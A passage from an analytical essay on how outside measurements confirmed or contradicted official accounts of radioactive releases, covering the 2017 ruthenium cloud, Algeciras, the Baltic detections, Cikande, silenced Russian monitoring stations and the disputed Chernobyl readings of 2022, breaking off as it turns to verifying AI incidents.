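Several space organisations said that no satellite was missing. Ruthenium-106 would also make a poor satellite battery because its half-life is only about a year. The faint traces of ruthenium-103 are even harder to explain with a satellite, since the fuel would have had to go from a reactor into a battery, into orbit and back down within about a year and a half.

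The Russian argument about the soil is stronger. The deputy director of the Nuclear Safety Institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences said that if Mayak had been the source, investigators would have found contamination around it hundreds of thousands of times the norm. Officials said in December that the soil around the plant held no trace of ruthenium. Russia's own monitoring reports contradict that claim, recording up to 343 becquerels per square metre within 20 km of Mayak, compared with no more than about 90 anywhere in the rest of Europe. But those deposits are far below the level the deputy director described, and figures from different Russian sources differ by up to a factor of ten.

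In December 2017 CRIIRAD, a French association independent of governments, took eight soil samples around Mayak, where it could legally get no closer than about 16 km. Seven samples showed nothing abnormal, and the eighth, from the west-south-west, indicated a deposit of 580 to 1,200 becquerels per square metre. Masson and colleagues accept that this is less than one would expect from a major release. A narrow plume could have passed between the sampling points, or ruthenium that escaped as a gas could have settled farther away, but nobody has shown that either happened.

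The Nuclear Safety Institute then set up an international commission with experts from Germany, France, Finland, Sweden, Britain and Russia, which met in January and April 2018. The institute is a Russian state body, and its deputy director had already argued publicly that Mayak was not responsible. A representative of the Russian nuclear regulator told the commission that he had inspected Mayak in November and seen no anomalies from a month earlier, which taken literally means October, after the release. The members agreed on a release of about 100 TBq but concluded that they had too little data to confirm any explanation of its origin.

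### From a region to a plant

*Source reconstruction via deposition measurements of an undeclared radiological atmospheric release*, by Van Leuven, De Meutter and colleagues, lists seven published estimates of the source. All seven put it in the Urals, with releases between 130 and 1,100 TBq on dates from 23 to 26 September. Five give Mayak as the location. One, by Le Brazidec and colleagues, gives a rectangle of about 110 by 125 km that includes Mayak.

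The remaining estimate, a Russian one by Shershakov, Borodin and Tsaturov (2019), puts the release at 500 TBq, on 25 or 26 September, in the southern or central Urals. Sangiorgi and colleagues cite this work as support for a ground-level source there. The estimate doesn't identify a plant, but it contradicts both the satellite theory and the suggestion that the ruthenium came from Romania or Italy. Researchers on different sides of the dispute thus agree on the region, though their estimates of the amount differ by a factor of several.

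The seven studies that agree are not fully independent, because they mostly rely on the same air measurements. Van Leuven and colleagues instead used 30 measurements of rainwater and fallout, all taken more than 1,000 km from Mayak, and found that such deposits alone could locate the source. In a test with simulated data, air measurements located it more precisely, since air samplers detect smaller amounts. The team searched only between 40° and 80° east, so it did not test whether the deposits could also have come from central Europe.

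The detection is beyond dispute, since Russia's own weather service reported the ruthenium. The evidence that the release came from the Urals is strong, but the case against Mayak rests on elimination and on what the plant does. Mayak is the site that best fits the wind, it reprocesses the right kind of fuel, and it had a reason to use that fuel early. Dimitrovgrad, another Russian nuclear site, is further west, between the Volga and the Urals, and a source there would fit fewer of the readings. As in 1986, the evidence against the state is therefore firmer than the evidence against a particular plant. Masson and colleagues call Mayak only a likely candidate.

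Outside measurements cannot show which part of the plant failed or whether its managers knew. The plant's chimney filters, its process records and soil samples from closer than 16 km could show this, but Russia controls all of them.

Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may have had no duty to report the release under the Early Notification Convention, since the levels abroad were harmless. A government could use that argument to explain its silence, but Russia has instead denied that the release came from its plants. No state has declared the release, and Van Leuven and colleagues still called it undisclosed in the mid-2020s.

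## Other cases where measurements confirmed or contradicted an official account

Some governments have responded to foreign readings differently from Russia in 2017. Spain confirmed in 1998 that a steelworks had released caesium, and Indonesia traced contaminated exports to a metal plant in 2025 and later put the plant's director on trial. No state has admitted to the release that air filters around the Baltic detected in June 2020. After the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, readings from neighbouring countries agreed with the official statements, but the instruments were very unlikely to show anything else.

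### A melted source near Algeciras

Scrap metal sometimes contains a radioactive source from old medical or industrial equipment. In the early hours of 30 May 1998, a furnace melting scrap at the Acerinox stainless-steel works in Los Barrios, near Algeciras in southern Spain, melted a source of caesium-137, and some of the caesium escaped into the air. On 9 June, the Swiss government announced that its network had measured levels up to 1,000 times background and that it did not know where they came from. France and Italy had similar readings, according to *ARAC Modeling of the Algeciras, Spain Steel Mill CS-137 Release* (Vogt, Pobanz and colleagues, 1999).

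Acerinox had suspected a problem since 2 June but wanted confirmation before calling the authorities. It told Spain's nuclear regulator, the CSN, on 9 June, according to the regulator's president, Juan Manuel Kindelán, who answered questions in parliament on 30 June (Congreso de los Diputados, 1998). Vogt and colleagues date the company's report to 10 June. Accounts also differ on when the public heard. According to Drago (1998), in *SPAIN*, the CSN issued a press release on 11 June, and the environment minister learned of the accident from it. Kindelán said his staff had just finished analysing their inspectors' results in the early hours of 12 June when they heard of the French and Italian readings, and that they then informed everyone.

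The opposition suspected that the CSN had kept quiet until other governments published. Given the company's report, Spain would probably have announced the accident anyway, though perhaps later and in less detail.

One member of parliament asked how Spain could have missed a cloud that other countries had measured at 1,000 times the natural level of radiation. The 1,000-fold figure, which was Swiss, makes sense only for caesium in air, which is normally around one microbecquerel per cubic metre. Papastefanou reports 1,000 to 2,000 microbecquerels per cubic metre in southern France around 2 June. Even the higher value is far too low for a dose-rate station to detect, so neither the Spanish nor the French automatic stations reacted. Only air samplers could pick it up, and Kindelán named one in Spain that had, at Palomares on the south-east coast.

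His answer did not cover everything. The same member pointed out that the CSN's first press release, on 12 June, had mentioned readings at the Madrid station and that a later version left them out. If the cloud had reached Madrid, it had crossed Spain, but the CSN maintained that the wind had carried it away from the peninsula.

A modelling group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ARAC, learned of the accident from the news and estimated the release from air measurements across Europe. The first 24 measurements suggested 4 TBq, and 100 measurements brought that down to 1.9. On 30 June the CSN sent its own estimate of 0.3 to 3 TBq, released between 1 and 3 a.m. universal time on 30 May. The group's figure lay inside that range, and its release time had been wrong by ten hours. A tenfold range is easy to hit, however. The rough dilution factor used above for the ruthenium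 cloud gives another check:

1.9 × 10¹² becquerels × 10⁻¹⁵ per cubic metre = 0.0019 becquerels per cubic metre

That is 1,900 microbecquerels, near the top of the range in southern France, about 1,200 km from Los Barrios. Dilution varies so much with the weather that the close agreement is partly luck.

Spain admitted the melting but was slower to accept that the readings abroad came from the furnace. Kindelán told parliament that nobody had yet proved the link, because the Spanish and French weather services had calculated trajectories in every direction, and he accepted it only as a working hypothesis. The CSN found contamination at the steelworks and at two plants that had received its dust, and traces of caesium in six of the 376 people it examined.

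A month after the accident, the CSN knew that all the scrap melted that day had come from abroad, but it could not say who had lost the source. The radiation detector at the port entrance had been out of use between 25 May and 2 June. Nuclear Engineering International instead reported that the source went undetected because it was still inside its shielding when the scrap was screened.

### The Baltic filters of June 2020

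On 26 June 2020 Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, tweeted that its Stockholm station had detected caesium-134, caesium-137 and ruthenium-103 on 22 and 23 June, at levels harmless to health. Three days is about as fast as the station can report. His map, described in ScienceAlert's *Unexpected radiation spike detected over Europe, authorities say* (2020), showed a possible source area mostly in Russia but also in parts of Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Norway. He added that narrowing down the source further was outside the CTBTO's mandate.

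National samplers had already detected iodine-131 in the far north of Norway in early June, and cobalt-60, ruthenium-103 and both caesium isotopes in Helsinki on 16 and 17 June (Rofer 2020). The IAEA started its inquiry after journalists asked about Zerbo's tweet. On 27 June it asked 44 member states in the European region what they had measured and whether they had had a release. According to the IAEA's *Ruthenium and Cesium detections in air in Europe* (2020), 37 had replied by 2 July, and ten countries it had not asked also sent information. Only Estonia, Finland and Sweden reported raised levels, at most 22 microbecquerels per cubic metre for any one radionuclide. Every state that replied, including Russia, said it knew of no event on its territory that could explain them. The IAEA concluded that it could not locate the source without a report from the state of origin.

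The Dutch public health institute had already suggested a source in Russia and possibly a damaged fuel element, according to the Associated Press's *UN agency* (2020). Russian officials denied any incident within three days of the tweet, in statements collected in RFE/RL's *Russia Denies Nuclear Incident Following Detection Of Isotopes In Northern Europe* (2020). Rosenergoatom, which runs Russia's nuclear power stations, said its plants in the Leningrad region and on the Kola peninsula were working normally and that radiation levels there had not changed. The Kremlin's spokesman said Russia's monitoring system had registered no "threatening situations or emergencies".

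Both statements could be true even if one of those plants was the source. Ingremeau and Saunier (2022), in *Investigations on the source term of the detection of radionuclides*, estimate that several tens of billions of becquerels escaped between 13 and 22 June. If the total was 30 billion, released evenly over nine days, the plant emitted about 40,000 becquerels a second. A kilometre downwind, ordinary dispersion would leave something like 0.4 becquerels per cubic metre of air, which for this mixture would add about 0.1 nanosieverts per hour to a background of around 80. The plant's dose-rate stations would have shown nothing unusual. Filters in its chimneys would have shown the release, but Rosenergoatom did not mention them in its statement.

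Ingremeau and Saunier of IRSN tested 348 possible source locations from Germany to western Russia. Only for a source in the Leningrad region were all the calculated concentrations within a factor of five of the measured ones. More than 80% were still within that range for sources in an area that reached into eastern Estonia, so the weather alone does not rule out a source outside Russia. The analysis also rested on very few detections.

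The mixture of radionuclides best matched the resin that cleans a reactor's cooling water, which traps corrosion products and anything that leaks from damaged fuel. Cobalt-60 forms when neutrons strike corroded metal in the cooling system, whereas caesium and ruthenium come from the fuel. The resin must have been a few months old, because short-lived iodine was missing but some ruthenium-103 was left.

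The reactor was probably a pressurised-water type. The filters held 1.2 to 1.7 times as much caesium-134 as caesium-137, while fuel from an RBMK, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, typically gives about half as much caesium-134 as caesium-137. The Leningrad plant has reactors of both types.

Ingremeau and Saunier could not explain how resin got into the air. They considered a fire, overheating inside the reactor, and an accident while workers were moving the resin to storage, but none fitted all the measurements. They also found at least eight similar sets of detections near the Finnish–Russian border since 2012, and could suggest only a possible origin for each.

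### Shrimp from Cikande

In early August 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found caesium-137 in frozen shrimp from the Indonesian exporter BMS Foods, at about 68 becquerels per kilogram. A shipment of cloves from another Indonesian company set off a radiation alert at the port of Los Angeles and Long Beach, and one sample had 732 becquerels per kilogram. Both values are below the FDA's intervention level of 1,200, but the agency stopped the shipments. It warned the public on 19 August (S&P Global, 2025).

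Indonesia's government had made no statement for the US finding to contradict. TRT World's *Indonesia probes radioactive leak tied to scrap metal plant near Jakarta* reports that the country has no nuclear power plants and began scanning the industrial estate at Cikande, 68 km from Jakarta, only after the finding. Hayati's (2025) *Indonesia seals factory over radioactive contamination allegations* reports that by 15 September the government had sealed Peter Metal Technology, a metal plant on the estate, as the suspected source. Officials examined more than 1,500 workers and residents and found nine who had been exposed.

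Indonesia also reported the contamination to the IAEA. The form, IAEA's *EMERCON Advisory* (2025), is marked "No" for whether it is an official notification under the Early Notification Convention. That answer is defensible, because the caesium left the country in freezer containers at levels below the American limit, which is hard to describe as a release of radiological significance for another state. The case shows how much contamination can cross a border without the Convention applying.

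Indonesia's account then changed several times. Investigators first looked for a foreign source, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia probes foreign source of Cesium-137 contamination* (2025). In the same article, a minister calls the area safe and gives the radiation level as 40 nanosieverts per hour, which is normal, although workers had dealt with only one of the six contaminated spots then known. A normal dose rate at one spot is weak evidence about dust inside nearby buildings. The number of known spots later rose to ten. *Indonesia finds Caesium-137 contamination in 22 factories after US shrimp alert* (Isaac, 2025) reports that officials said on 8 October that they had found traces of caesium in 22 factories.

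In December the government's task force announced that the plant had bought its contaminated scrap from domestic suppliers (Pratiwi, 2025, in *Indonesia*). The caesium may be impossible to trace further, because the database of radioactive sources listed in Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2025) slides on Indonesian forensic practice covers only material from 2010 onwards.

Although the United States could not inspect Cikande, it could block shrimp imports. The FDA will not admit goods from the two exporters until they show that they have dealt with the cause, and since 31 October 2025 it has required certificates for shrimp and spices from Java and the Sumatran province of Lampung. These restrictions gave Indonesia a commercial reason to find the source, which no country had in the Baltic case.

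The plant's director, Lin Jingzhang, was on trial in July 2026. Internationalmedia.co.id's *Misteri Limbah Radioaktif Cikande Terkuak* (2026) summarises the indictment, which alleges that in May 2025 he let a local man take slag and sand from the plant, and that the material ended up as landfill at a scrapyard. Prosecutors put the cost of restoring the land at about 4.4 billion rupiah. If the allegation is correct, contaminated waste was leaving the plant more than two months before anyone measured caesium in the shrimp. In October 2026, Liputan6's *Kontaminasi Cesium-137 di Cikande Terkendali, Pengawasan Tetap Berlanjut* (2026) reported that the contamination was under control and that the task force was installing radiation detectors on the estate and monitoring factory emissions.

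### Normal readings after the strikes on Iran

When Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA reported no rise in radiation outside them. It relied on Iran's own regulator for information about the areas around the sites. The independent evidence was a set of normal readings from the wider Gulf region, which the IAEA's director general cited from IRMIS.

Those readings could not have shown whether uranium had spread from the enrichment plants. Iran's most highly enriched material was a little over 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. At about 1.3 billion becquerels per kilogram, the stock amounts to roughly half a terabecquerel. That is about a five-hundredth of the common estimate for the 2017 ruthenium release, which no dose-rate station could detect. Uranium also gives off most of its energy as alpha particles, which travel only a few centimetres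 in air and never reach a probe a metre above the ground.

Air filters would have been a better test. By the same rough dilution factor, if the whole stock had become airborne, the concentration at 1,000 km would have been 500 microbecquerels per cubic metre, which a laboratory that separates uranium chemically could measure. Any real release would have been a small fraction of that. The Gulf readings are much better evidence about Iran's power reactor at Bushehr, on the Gulf coast, because serious damage there would have released iodine and caesium that stations across the water could have detected.

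A normal reading is therefore informative only if the wind blew towards the instrument and the instrument would have reacted to a release. One reading from the Algeciras case meets both conditions, at least according to ARAC's model, which put a significant amount of caesium over the Balearic Islands. A sampler there found none above its detection limit. Vogt and colleagues could not explain the difference, so the reading counts as evidence against their reconstruction of the cloud's path.

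### When governments admitted a release

| Case | Official account | Outside measurement | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeciras, 1998 | Spain announced a melted source | Caesium on air filters in France, Italy and Switzerland | Swiss announcement 10 days after the release, Spanish one 12 or 13 | Release admitted; owner of the source unknown |
| Northern Europe, 2020 | Every state that replied to the IAEA, including Russia, knew of no event | Reactor products on filters in Finland, Sweden and Estonia | Russian denials within 3 days of the CTBTO's tweet | No admission |
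| Cikande, 2025 | None before the US finding | Caesium in shrimp and cloves shipped to the US | Plant sealed about six weeks after the first finding | Source found; director on trial |
| Iran, 2025 | No rise outside the sites | Normal dose rates in the Gulf region | Same month | Agreement, but no test of a uranium release |

Spain and Indonesia admitted a release, but neither had denied one beforehand. In both countries the company responsible was private, so the government could blame it without blaming itself. Russia had denied an incident in both 2017 and 2020, and the plants under suspicion belonged to a state corporation. It kept its position in both cases after more measurements. The Soviet Union admitted an accident in 1986 after first claiming to know nothing, but its leaders already expected others to find out. These cases are too few to separate the effects of ownership, an earlier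 denial and the size of the release. The Baltic levels were so low that Russia could ignore them with few consequences.

What investigators learned depended mostly on whether they had access to the site. Inspectors at Los Barrios and Cikande identified the furnace or the plant within days or weeks. For the Baltic release, analysts with good filters and a good model narrowed the source only to a region and a type of reactor. After two years of work, Ingremeau and Saunier still wrote that what happened "remains unknown".

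The origin of a radioactive source can remain unknown even after an accident is admitted. Kindelán told parliament that steelworks and other plants around the world were known to have melted caesium sources 24 times since 1983, and that in nine of those cases nobody had established where the source came from or how strong it was.

### Releases that nobody detected

The table includes only cases that somebody measured, so it cannot show how often a release goes unnoticed. Kindelán conceded that other sources might have been melted without anyone knowing. He thought that environmental monitoring in advanced countries would reveal any serious consequences, which is plausible for dangerous levels but not for small ones. Some industrial gauges hold less than a billion becquerels. By the same dilution factor, a source of that size released entirely into the air would add one microbecquerel per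 cubic metre at 1,000 km, about as much caesium as the air normally contains.

Some discoveries of contamination depend on luck. RELIR's *Caesium-137 source smelted with scrap metal* describes a smelting company in Britain that found caesium in a consignment of more than 1,000 tonnes of steel dust pellets from a foreign steelworks. The company had already smelted some of the pellets, and it noticed the caesium only because it was surveying its site for natural radioactivity. The caesium had probably come from an industrial gauge that went missing when a section of plant was sent for recycling. At Cikande, the contamination might have lasted much longer if the shrimp factory had sold only to local customers.

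The gap distorts the comparison in two directions. The table leaves out governments that successfully concealed a release, which makes admissions look more common than they are. It also leaves out governments that reported a release before anyone else measured it, because there was no official silence to contradict. Counting admissions and denials among known cases therefore doesn't show how honest governments usually are.

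Detections also cluster where the samplers are. The repeated findings near the Finnish–Russian border may reflect Finland's filters as much as the reactors nearby, since only a laboratory looking for a few microbecquerels will find them. A reactor with the same leaks in a region without such samplers would have no record of unexplained detections.

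## Who controls the sensors: silent stations, false readings and citizen networks

The operator of a radiation sampler can stop sending its data. Governments run most dose-rate networks, and institutions in the host country operate the CTBTO's stations, so a state suspected of a release often controls the instruments closest to the suspected source.

### Five Russian stations stop sending

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site at Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees. Rosatom said the accident involved "isotopic power sources". Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reports that analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California instead concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. They used satellite images and ship-tracking data, which placed a Rosatom vessel for nuclear cargo at the scene.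 On 21 August the Kremlin's spokesman appeared to confirm their conclusion.

By 13 August, only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations in the test-ban network were still sending data to Vienna. The dates in the table come from The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors Went Silent Following Rocket Explosion* (2019), Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) and the German broadcaster DW. The plume dates are from a simulation that the CTBTO's Lassina Zerbo posted on Twitter.

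| Station | Part of Russia | Stopped sending | Simulated arrival of the plume | Sending again by about 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | West | 10 August | 10 August | Not reported |
| Kirov | West | 10 August | 11 August | Not reported |
| Zalesovo | Southern Siberia | 13 August | 13 August | Not reported |
| Bilibino | Far east | 13 August | Outside the simulated area | Yes |
| Peleduy | East | By 13 August | Not reported | Yes |

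Russian officials told the CTBTO that the Dubna and Kirov stations had "communication and network issues", according to a Reuters report in The Fiji Times. Reuters' *Kremlin says no cause for alarm after nuclear sensors go offline* (2019) reported the Kremlin's statement that there was nothing to worry about. On 20 August, deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov argued instead that sending the data was "strictly voluntary" and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. Russia would not have needed to claim a right to withhold data if it had only a network fault to explain.

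Pollack (2019), in *Guest Post*, cites a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. As a rough example, if each station broke down once every hundred days on average, the chance of any five of the seven failing in a given four-day period would be about two in a million. But this applies only to independent failures. If the stations shared a communications link, one fault could have silenced them all.

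The pattern of outages is stronger evidence than the odds. The three stations in the path of the simulated plume all stopped sending data on or just before the day it was due to arrive, and none had resumed when Peleduy and Bilibino began sending their missing data. Bilibino's outage is harder to explain as concealment because the station was outside the simulated area. The case for a deliberate shutdown is therefore strong but circumstantial.

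Stopping on 10 August was also early enough to withhold all the important data, because a filter takes three days to process and the spectrum for air sampled that day would have reached Vienna around the 13th.

Russia's own weather service, Roshydromet, later published data that partly show what the filters might have held. On the day of the explosion, it detected strontium-91, barium-139, barium-140 and lanthanum-140 in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Barium-139 has a half-life of 83 minutes, so nuclear fission must have occurred within hours before the measurement, which does not happen in a battery powered by a decaying isotope. A University of Vienna log of the event (2019) also treats the list as a sign of a reactor accident. By the time the plume reached Dubna two days later, the barium-139 would have decayed away and only about 3% of the strontium-91 would have been left. But 90%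 of the barium-140 would have remained, and the network specifies its sensitivity for that radionuclide. Pollack suggests that Russia may have wanted to avoid alarm at home or to hide details of the engine's design, though the Roshydromet list reveals little about the engine beyond the fission.

Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute told Reuters that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. That was true of the explosion itself, since Bellona, an environmental organisation, quotes the CTBTO as saying that four of its stations detected an event that coincided with the explosion. It is less certain for the radioactive material, because DW describes a model in which the clouds stayed almost entirely over Russian territory, where the silent stations were best placed to sample them.

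### Why nobody could make Russia resume

Russia had ratified the test-ban treaty in 2000, but the treaty is not in force, so the CTBTO could not require Russia to transmit data. Zerbo's staff could only keep asking their Russian colleagues to restart the stations. If the treaty were in force, its members could suspend the rights of a state that failed to comply, or take the matter to the United Nations. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American non-governmental group, accepted that Russia might want to hide the details of a missile engine, but said this did not justify cutting off test-ban data.

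The Early Notification Convention did not help either. Russia told the IAEA that it did not apply because the site was not a facility "for the peaceful use of nuclear energy". It added that radiation in the region was back to normal, and cited its own automatic monitoring system as proof. The Convention's list is not limited to peaceful facilities. It covers reactors "wherever located", which on a plain reading includes one in a missile, but it covers isotopic power sources only in spacecraft. The accident would therefore be covered if it involved a reactor, as the Middlebury analysts described, but not if it involved only an isotopic power source, as Rosatom described.

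### A third of Spain's alert network

Stations can also go silent when no government is hiding anything. According to the police, two people who had worked on the maintenance of Spain's national radioactivity alert network disabled some of its sensors between March and June 2021 (The Record's *Spanish police arrest two accused of hacking radioactivity alert system*). The police gave no motive. More than 300 of the 800 sensors lost their connection to the control centre, according to the police statement quoted by Gizmodo. Security Affairs' *Spain police arrested two men accused of cyber attacks* reports that this reduced detection even around nuclear power plants.

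If the 800 sensors were spread evenly over Spain, they would be about 25 km apart, and an evenly spread loss of 300 would widen the gaps to about 32 km. The remaining sensors would still have registered a large accident, but an alarm rule like Germany's, with its 30 km limit between stations, would often fail at that spacing. Losses concentrated around a plant would be more serious. Although Spain was not suspected of anything, people who knew its network from the inside could still damage it.

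### High readings at Chernobyl

Data were missing in the Spanish and Russian cases, but at Chernobyl in 2022 they were almost certainly wrong. Russian troops seized the exclusion zone on 24 February, and by the next morning dozens of dose-rate stations there had reported steep rises. Ecocentre, a Ukrainian state enterprise, ran the network. The 66 working probes were battery-powered and sent readings by radio to a base station in the town of Chernobyl, where a server processed the data for a public map and, normally, for the IAEA.

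The highest reading was 93 microsieverts per hour, at a station on the power plant site that normally shows about 7.7. A Finnish inspector told Zetter that a level above 100 for more than 48 hours would normally trigger an evacuation (*Radiation Spikes at Chernobyl*, 2023).

In a statement from Ukraine's nuclear regulator reproduced by EcoWatch (2022), Ecocentre's experts linked the rise to heavy military vehicles disturbing contaminated topsoil. The IAEA passed on this explanation on 25 February and called readings of up to 9.46 microsieverts per hour low. Zetter reports that the public map had already shown values ten times higher by then. The IAEA had relied on Ukraine's figures, and its direct feed from the network had stopped the day before. On 26 April, its director general was still citing heavy equipment movements, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Radiation level at Chornobyl NPP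 normal*.

Dust stirred up by military vehicles cannot explain the spikes. Wood, Beresford and colleagues (2023), in *Chornobyl radiation spikes are not due to military vehicles disturbing soil*, calculated the largest increase such dust could cause. They assumed that vehicles lifted all of the top 3 cm of soil within 50 m of a probe into the air, that it stayed there for an hour, and that the dust provided no shielding. The dose rate would rise to 2.2 times its normal level, or 3 times for a probe standing on concrete. The station at Ladyzychi, about 30 km south-east of the plant, showed 576 times its normal level, a rise of 60 microsieverts per hour. Its normal level must therefore have been about 0.1 microsieverts per hour, similar to an ordinary German station, so the soil there held little caesium to stir up.

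Wood and colleagues also ruled out a leak from the plant. The first probe to react was 17 km east of it. The wind never exceeded 6.4 km/h, so a plume would have taken well over two hours to reach that probe and would have affected the stations on its way. Some probes also showed large rises while their neighbours showed none. The readings returned to normal within days, whereas fallout on the ground would have kept them high for longer.

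Their own hypothesis is that military activity disrupted the base station's reception of the radio signals. They cite only one station in support, at Slavutych, outside the zone, where a probe from an older network connected by cable showed no rise. They do not explain how a disturbed signal would arrive as a plausible high reading instead of being lost.

### The claim of fabrication

Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher, argued in Reversemode's *What Really Happened in Chernobyl During the Beginning of the Russian Invasion* (2024) that somebody had probably inserted the readings. He counted 63 spikes at 42 stations, at only 13 points in time. Wood and colleagues counted 39 stations in much the same data. According to Zetter, groups of 7, 9 or 11 probes many kilometres apart often jumped at the same moment and fell back within 30 minutes to two hours. Santamarta also noted that the same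 network reported no spikes during the forest fires of April 2020, which moved far more caesium than any vehicle could. He considered interference with the probes extremely unlikely and thought the server was the most likely place for an alteration.

France's IRSN had doubted the official account from the start, saying it could find no coherent explanation and suggesting a technical malfunction. Ukraine's regulator later came to share some of these doubts. Reversemode's *Ukraine's nuclear regulator confirms Chernobyl's post-invasion radiation spikes had an 'abnormal origin'* (2024) describes a survey that the regulator led between June and December 2022, with Norwegian funding. The team took measurements where probes had recorded spikes and found levels similar to those before the invasion. Its paper called the soil theory "barely plausible" and recommended more research, but it did not name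 a cause or endorse the claim of fabrication. The IAEA did not answer Zetter's questions, and the Ukrainian agency that oversees Ecocentre told her it would consider an investigation only after the war.

By then the evidence was disappearing. Each probe stores its last 12,800 readings, about 17 months at one an hour, and Santamarta knows of nobody who retrieved them. Under both leading theories, the readings changed after they left the probe, so its records would show normal levels. Those records could have proved that the spikes were false, but not whether interference or a person had caused them. The server's hard drives might have settled that, but they are gone, and Ukrainian officials say Russian soldiers took them. Some stations also had air filters, which would have been an excellent check, but workers could not collect them during the occupation, and landmines made collection dangerous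 afterwards.

Zetter points out that both Russia and Ukraine had the access and a motive to fabricate the readings, if anyone did. Russia was accusing Ukraine of building a radioactive bomb at Chernobyl, and Ukraine had an interest in alarming its allies. No published evidence points to one over the other.

### What each safeguard misses

A digital signature like those on the CTBTO's data protects a reading only from the moment of signing. If the Chernobyl probes had signed their own readings, an alteration on the server would have been obvious, but a signature added by the server would have made false readings look authentic. EURDEP's label for verified readings offers even less protection, because the supplying government attaches it.

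Tamper detection on the equipment covers the step before signing. It can reveal that somebody opened an enclosure, but local operators have good reasons to do so, since at many stations they change the filter by hand each day. The two suspects in Spain had also once maintained the network. If a seal breaks, somebody has to travel to the station to find out why, which requires the host's cooperation.

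Stations abroad are the best protection against a country that doesn't report its radiation readings, provided the wind carries enough detectable material to them and they belong to a government with no stake in the matter. Belarus, the country closest to the Chernobyl plant, was where the Russian troops had come from, so its readings would have settled little.

Comparing readings with the weather and with neighbouring stations exposed the Chernobyl spikes without a site visit, because their pattern made no physical sense. False readings would be much harder to catch if someone invented them to match a transport model, with modest rises that moved downwind and faded slowly. The comparison also only works if the data are preserved. Wood and colleagues had to copy the readings by hand from SaveEcoBot, a Ukrainian non-profit's website that displayed each probe's data for about 14 days. They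 did so on 3 March, by which time the whole network had gone offline again.

One proposed remedy is to combine wired and wireless probes, so that one disruption cannot affect both. Adding a second kind of instrument, such as an air filter beside a dose-rate probe, gives more protection because a false reading on one would have to match the other to go unnoticed. Both remedies cost money and leave the equipment with the same operator.

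### Measurements by volunteers

Safecast is the best-known attempt to measure radiation independently of governments. Volunteers founded it after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, when people in Japan wanted readings for their own streets. Its main device, the bGeigie, is a portable Geiger counter with a GPS receiver and a memory card. Volunteers carry it on foot or mount it on a car, and it logs a reading every five seconds. They upload the log to a shared map.

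The bGeigie's tube registers about 334 pulses a minute for each microsievert per hour of caesium-137 radiation, roughly a third as many as the sensitive tube in a German station. At a normal level of 0.08 microsieverts per hour, it registers 27 pulses a minute. By the rule used for the German stations, it can reliably detect a rise of about 50 nanosieverts per hour in a minute, compared with 34 for the German probe. A car travelling at 60 km/h covers a kilometre in that minute, so the reading averages a narrow patch of contamination with its surroundings. The conversion from pulses to dose rate is correct only for caesium-137, and few volunteers can measure their own tube's pulse rate in a lead chamber, as BfS does.

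These errors are small on a map of contaminated ground, which the bGeigie was designed to produce. But like the fixed stations, it cannot detect a cloud as thin as the ruthenium cloud of 2017. The French association CRIIRAD could look for traces near Mayak because it had laboratory measurements. Those need equipment that most citizens' groups cannot afford, so the groups most independent of governments usually have the least sensitive instruments.

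Safecast's main defence against interference is that anyone can download its whole database without permission. Safecast (2022) explains that copies around the world would survive the loss of a server, and that its devices can store several years of readings. Santamarta used Safecast's data to show that the main roads in the exclusion zone had been nearly clean before the invasion, which is further evidence against the dust theory. But those readings came from earlier visits, and Safecast had no real-time monitors at Chernobyl, so in February 2022 its staff had to look for government data like everyone else. Its real-time devices now mostly report over mobile networks, whose failure was one of the main reasons Ukraine's public data disappeared.

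SaveEcoBot partly filled the gap by gathering readings from many official systems after the government's websites went down. Some had reportedly come under attack, others had lost power, and Safecast heard that the energy ministry was keeping its systems offline for security. SaveEcoBot's copies made the later analyses possible, but because it republished official readings, its map would have repeated any false value from the Ecocentre server.

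Reports from the public can repeat an error in the same way. *Open-Source Intelligence for Detection of Radiological Events and Syndromes*, a study of the invasion of Ukraine, used two systems that scan for early signs of health emergencies and found 16 reports within Chernobyl. It recommends using such reports as a supplement when official sensors are down. But if the 16 reports came from news stories about the public map, they should count as one source.

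Open maps also attract people who want to cause alarm. In December 2024, after drone sightings in the United States and an Israeli strike on weapons depots in Syria, claims of radiation spikes reached millions on social media, and some news outlets repeated them. In one of the two cases, according to Reversemode's *Addressing the Exploitation of Radiation Fear* (2025), the people behind the claims exploited a live map run by a company that makes personal dosimeters. A government can't switch off such a map, but nobody is required to check the readings on it.

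### Watching nuclear plants from orbit

Satellites can monitor nuclear plants without permission from the state they pass over or equipment on the ground. In May 2026, Bostani Nezhad and colleagues presented a Danish proposal to watch plants this way. Their software would automatically monitor every nuclear plant in the world and raise an alarm at signs of trouble. It would use both ordinary images and radar, which works at night and through cloud.

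Few reactors have exploded, so there are few accident images to train software on. The team therefore borrows methods for detecting fires, floods and structural damage, and data from natural disasters, which it expects to carry over to power plants. It combines these with new work on measuring steam from cooling towers and the temperature of cooling reservoirs. The team's conference abstract gives no detection or false-alarm rates. False alarms could be a serious problem, since a plant that stops for refuelling also stops producing steam.

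The method would suit an accident like Chernobyl's in 1986, which left a burning reactor and a ruined building, but it would miss releases that leave buildings intact. Nobody has reported any visible damage from the ruthenium release of 2017, for example. The method is also limited by image resolution. Wood and colleagues found that images from the European Sentinel satellites, which anyone can download, were too coarse to follow the military vehicles around Chernobyl.

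## What an AI incident leaves behind for outsiders to measure

In the nuclear cases, outsiders could test an official account against filters and dose-rate stations because six conditions held, at least roughly:

- The state responsible cannot take back a release once it is in the air.
- The wind carries the release across borders without anyone's permission.
- The signature is specific, as it was for the ruthenium-106 of 2017.
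- Analysts know the background, because most stations have years of ordinary readings.
- Some of the sensors stand in other jurisdictions.
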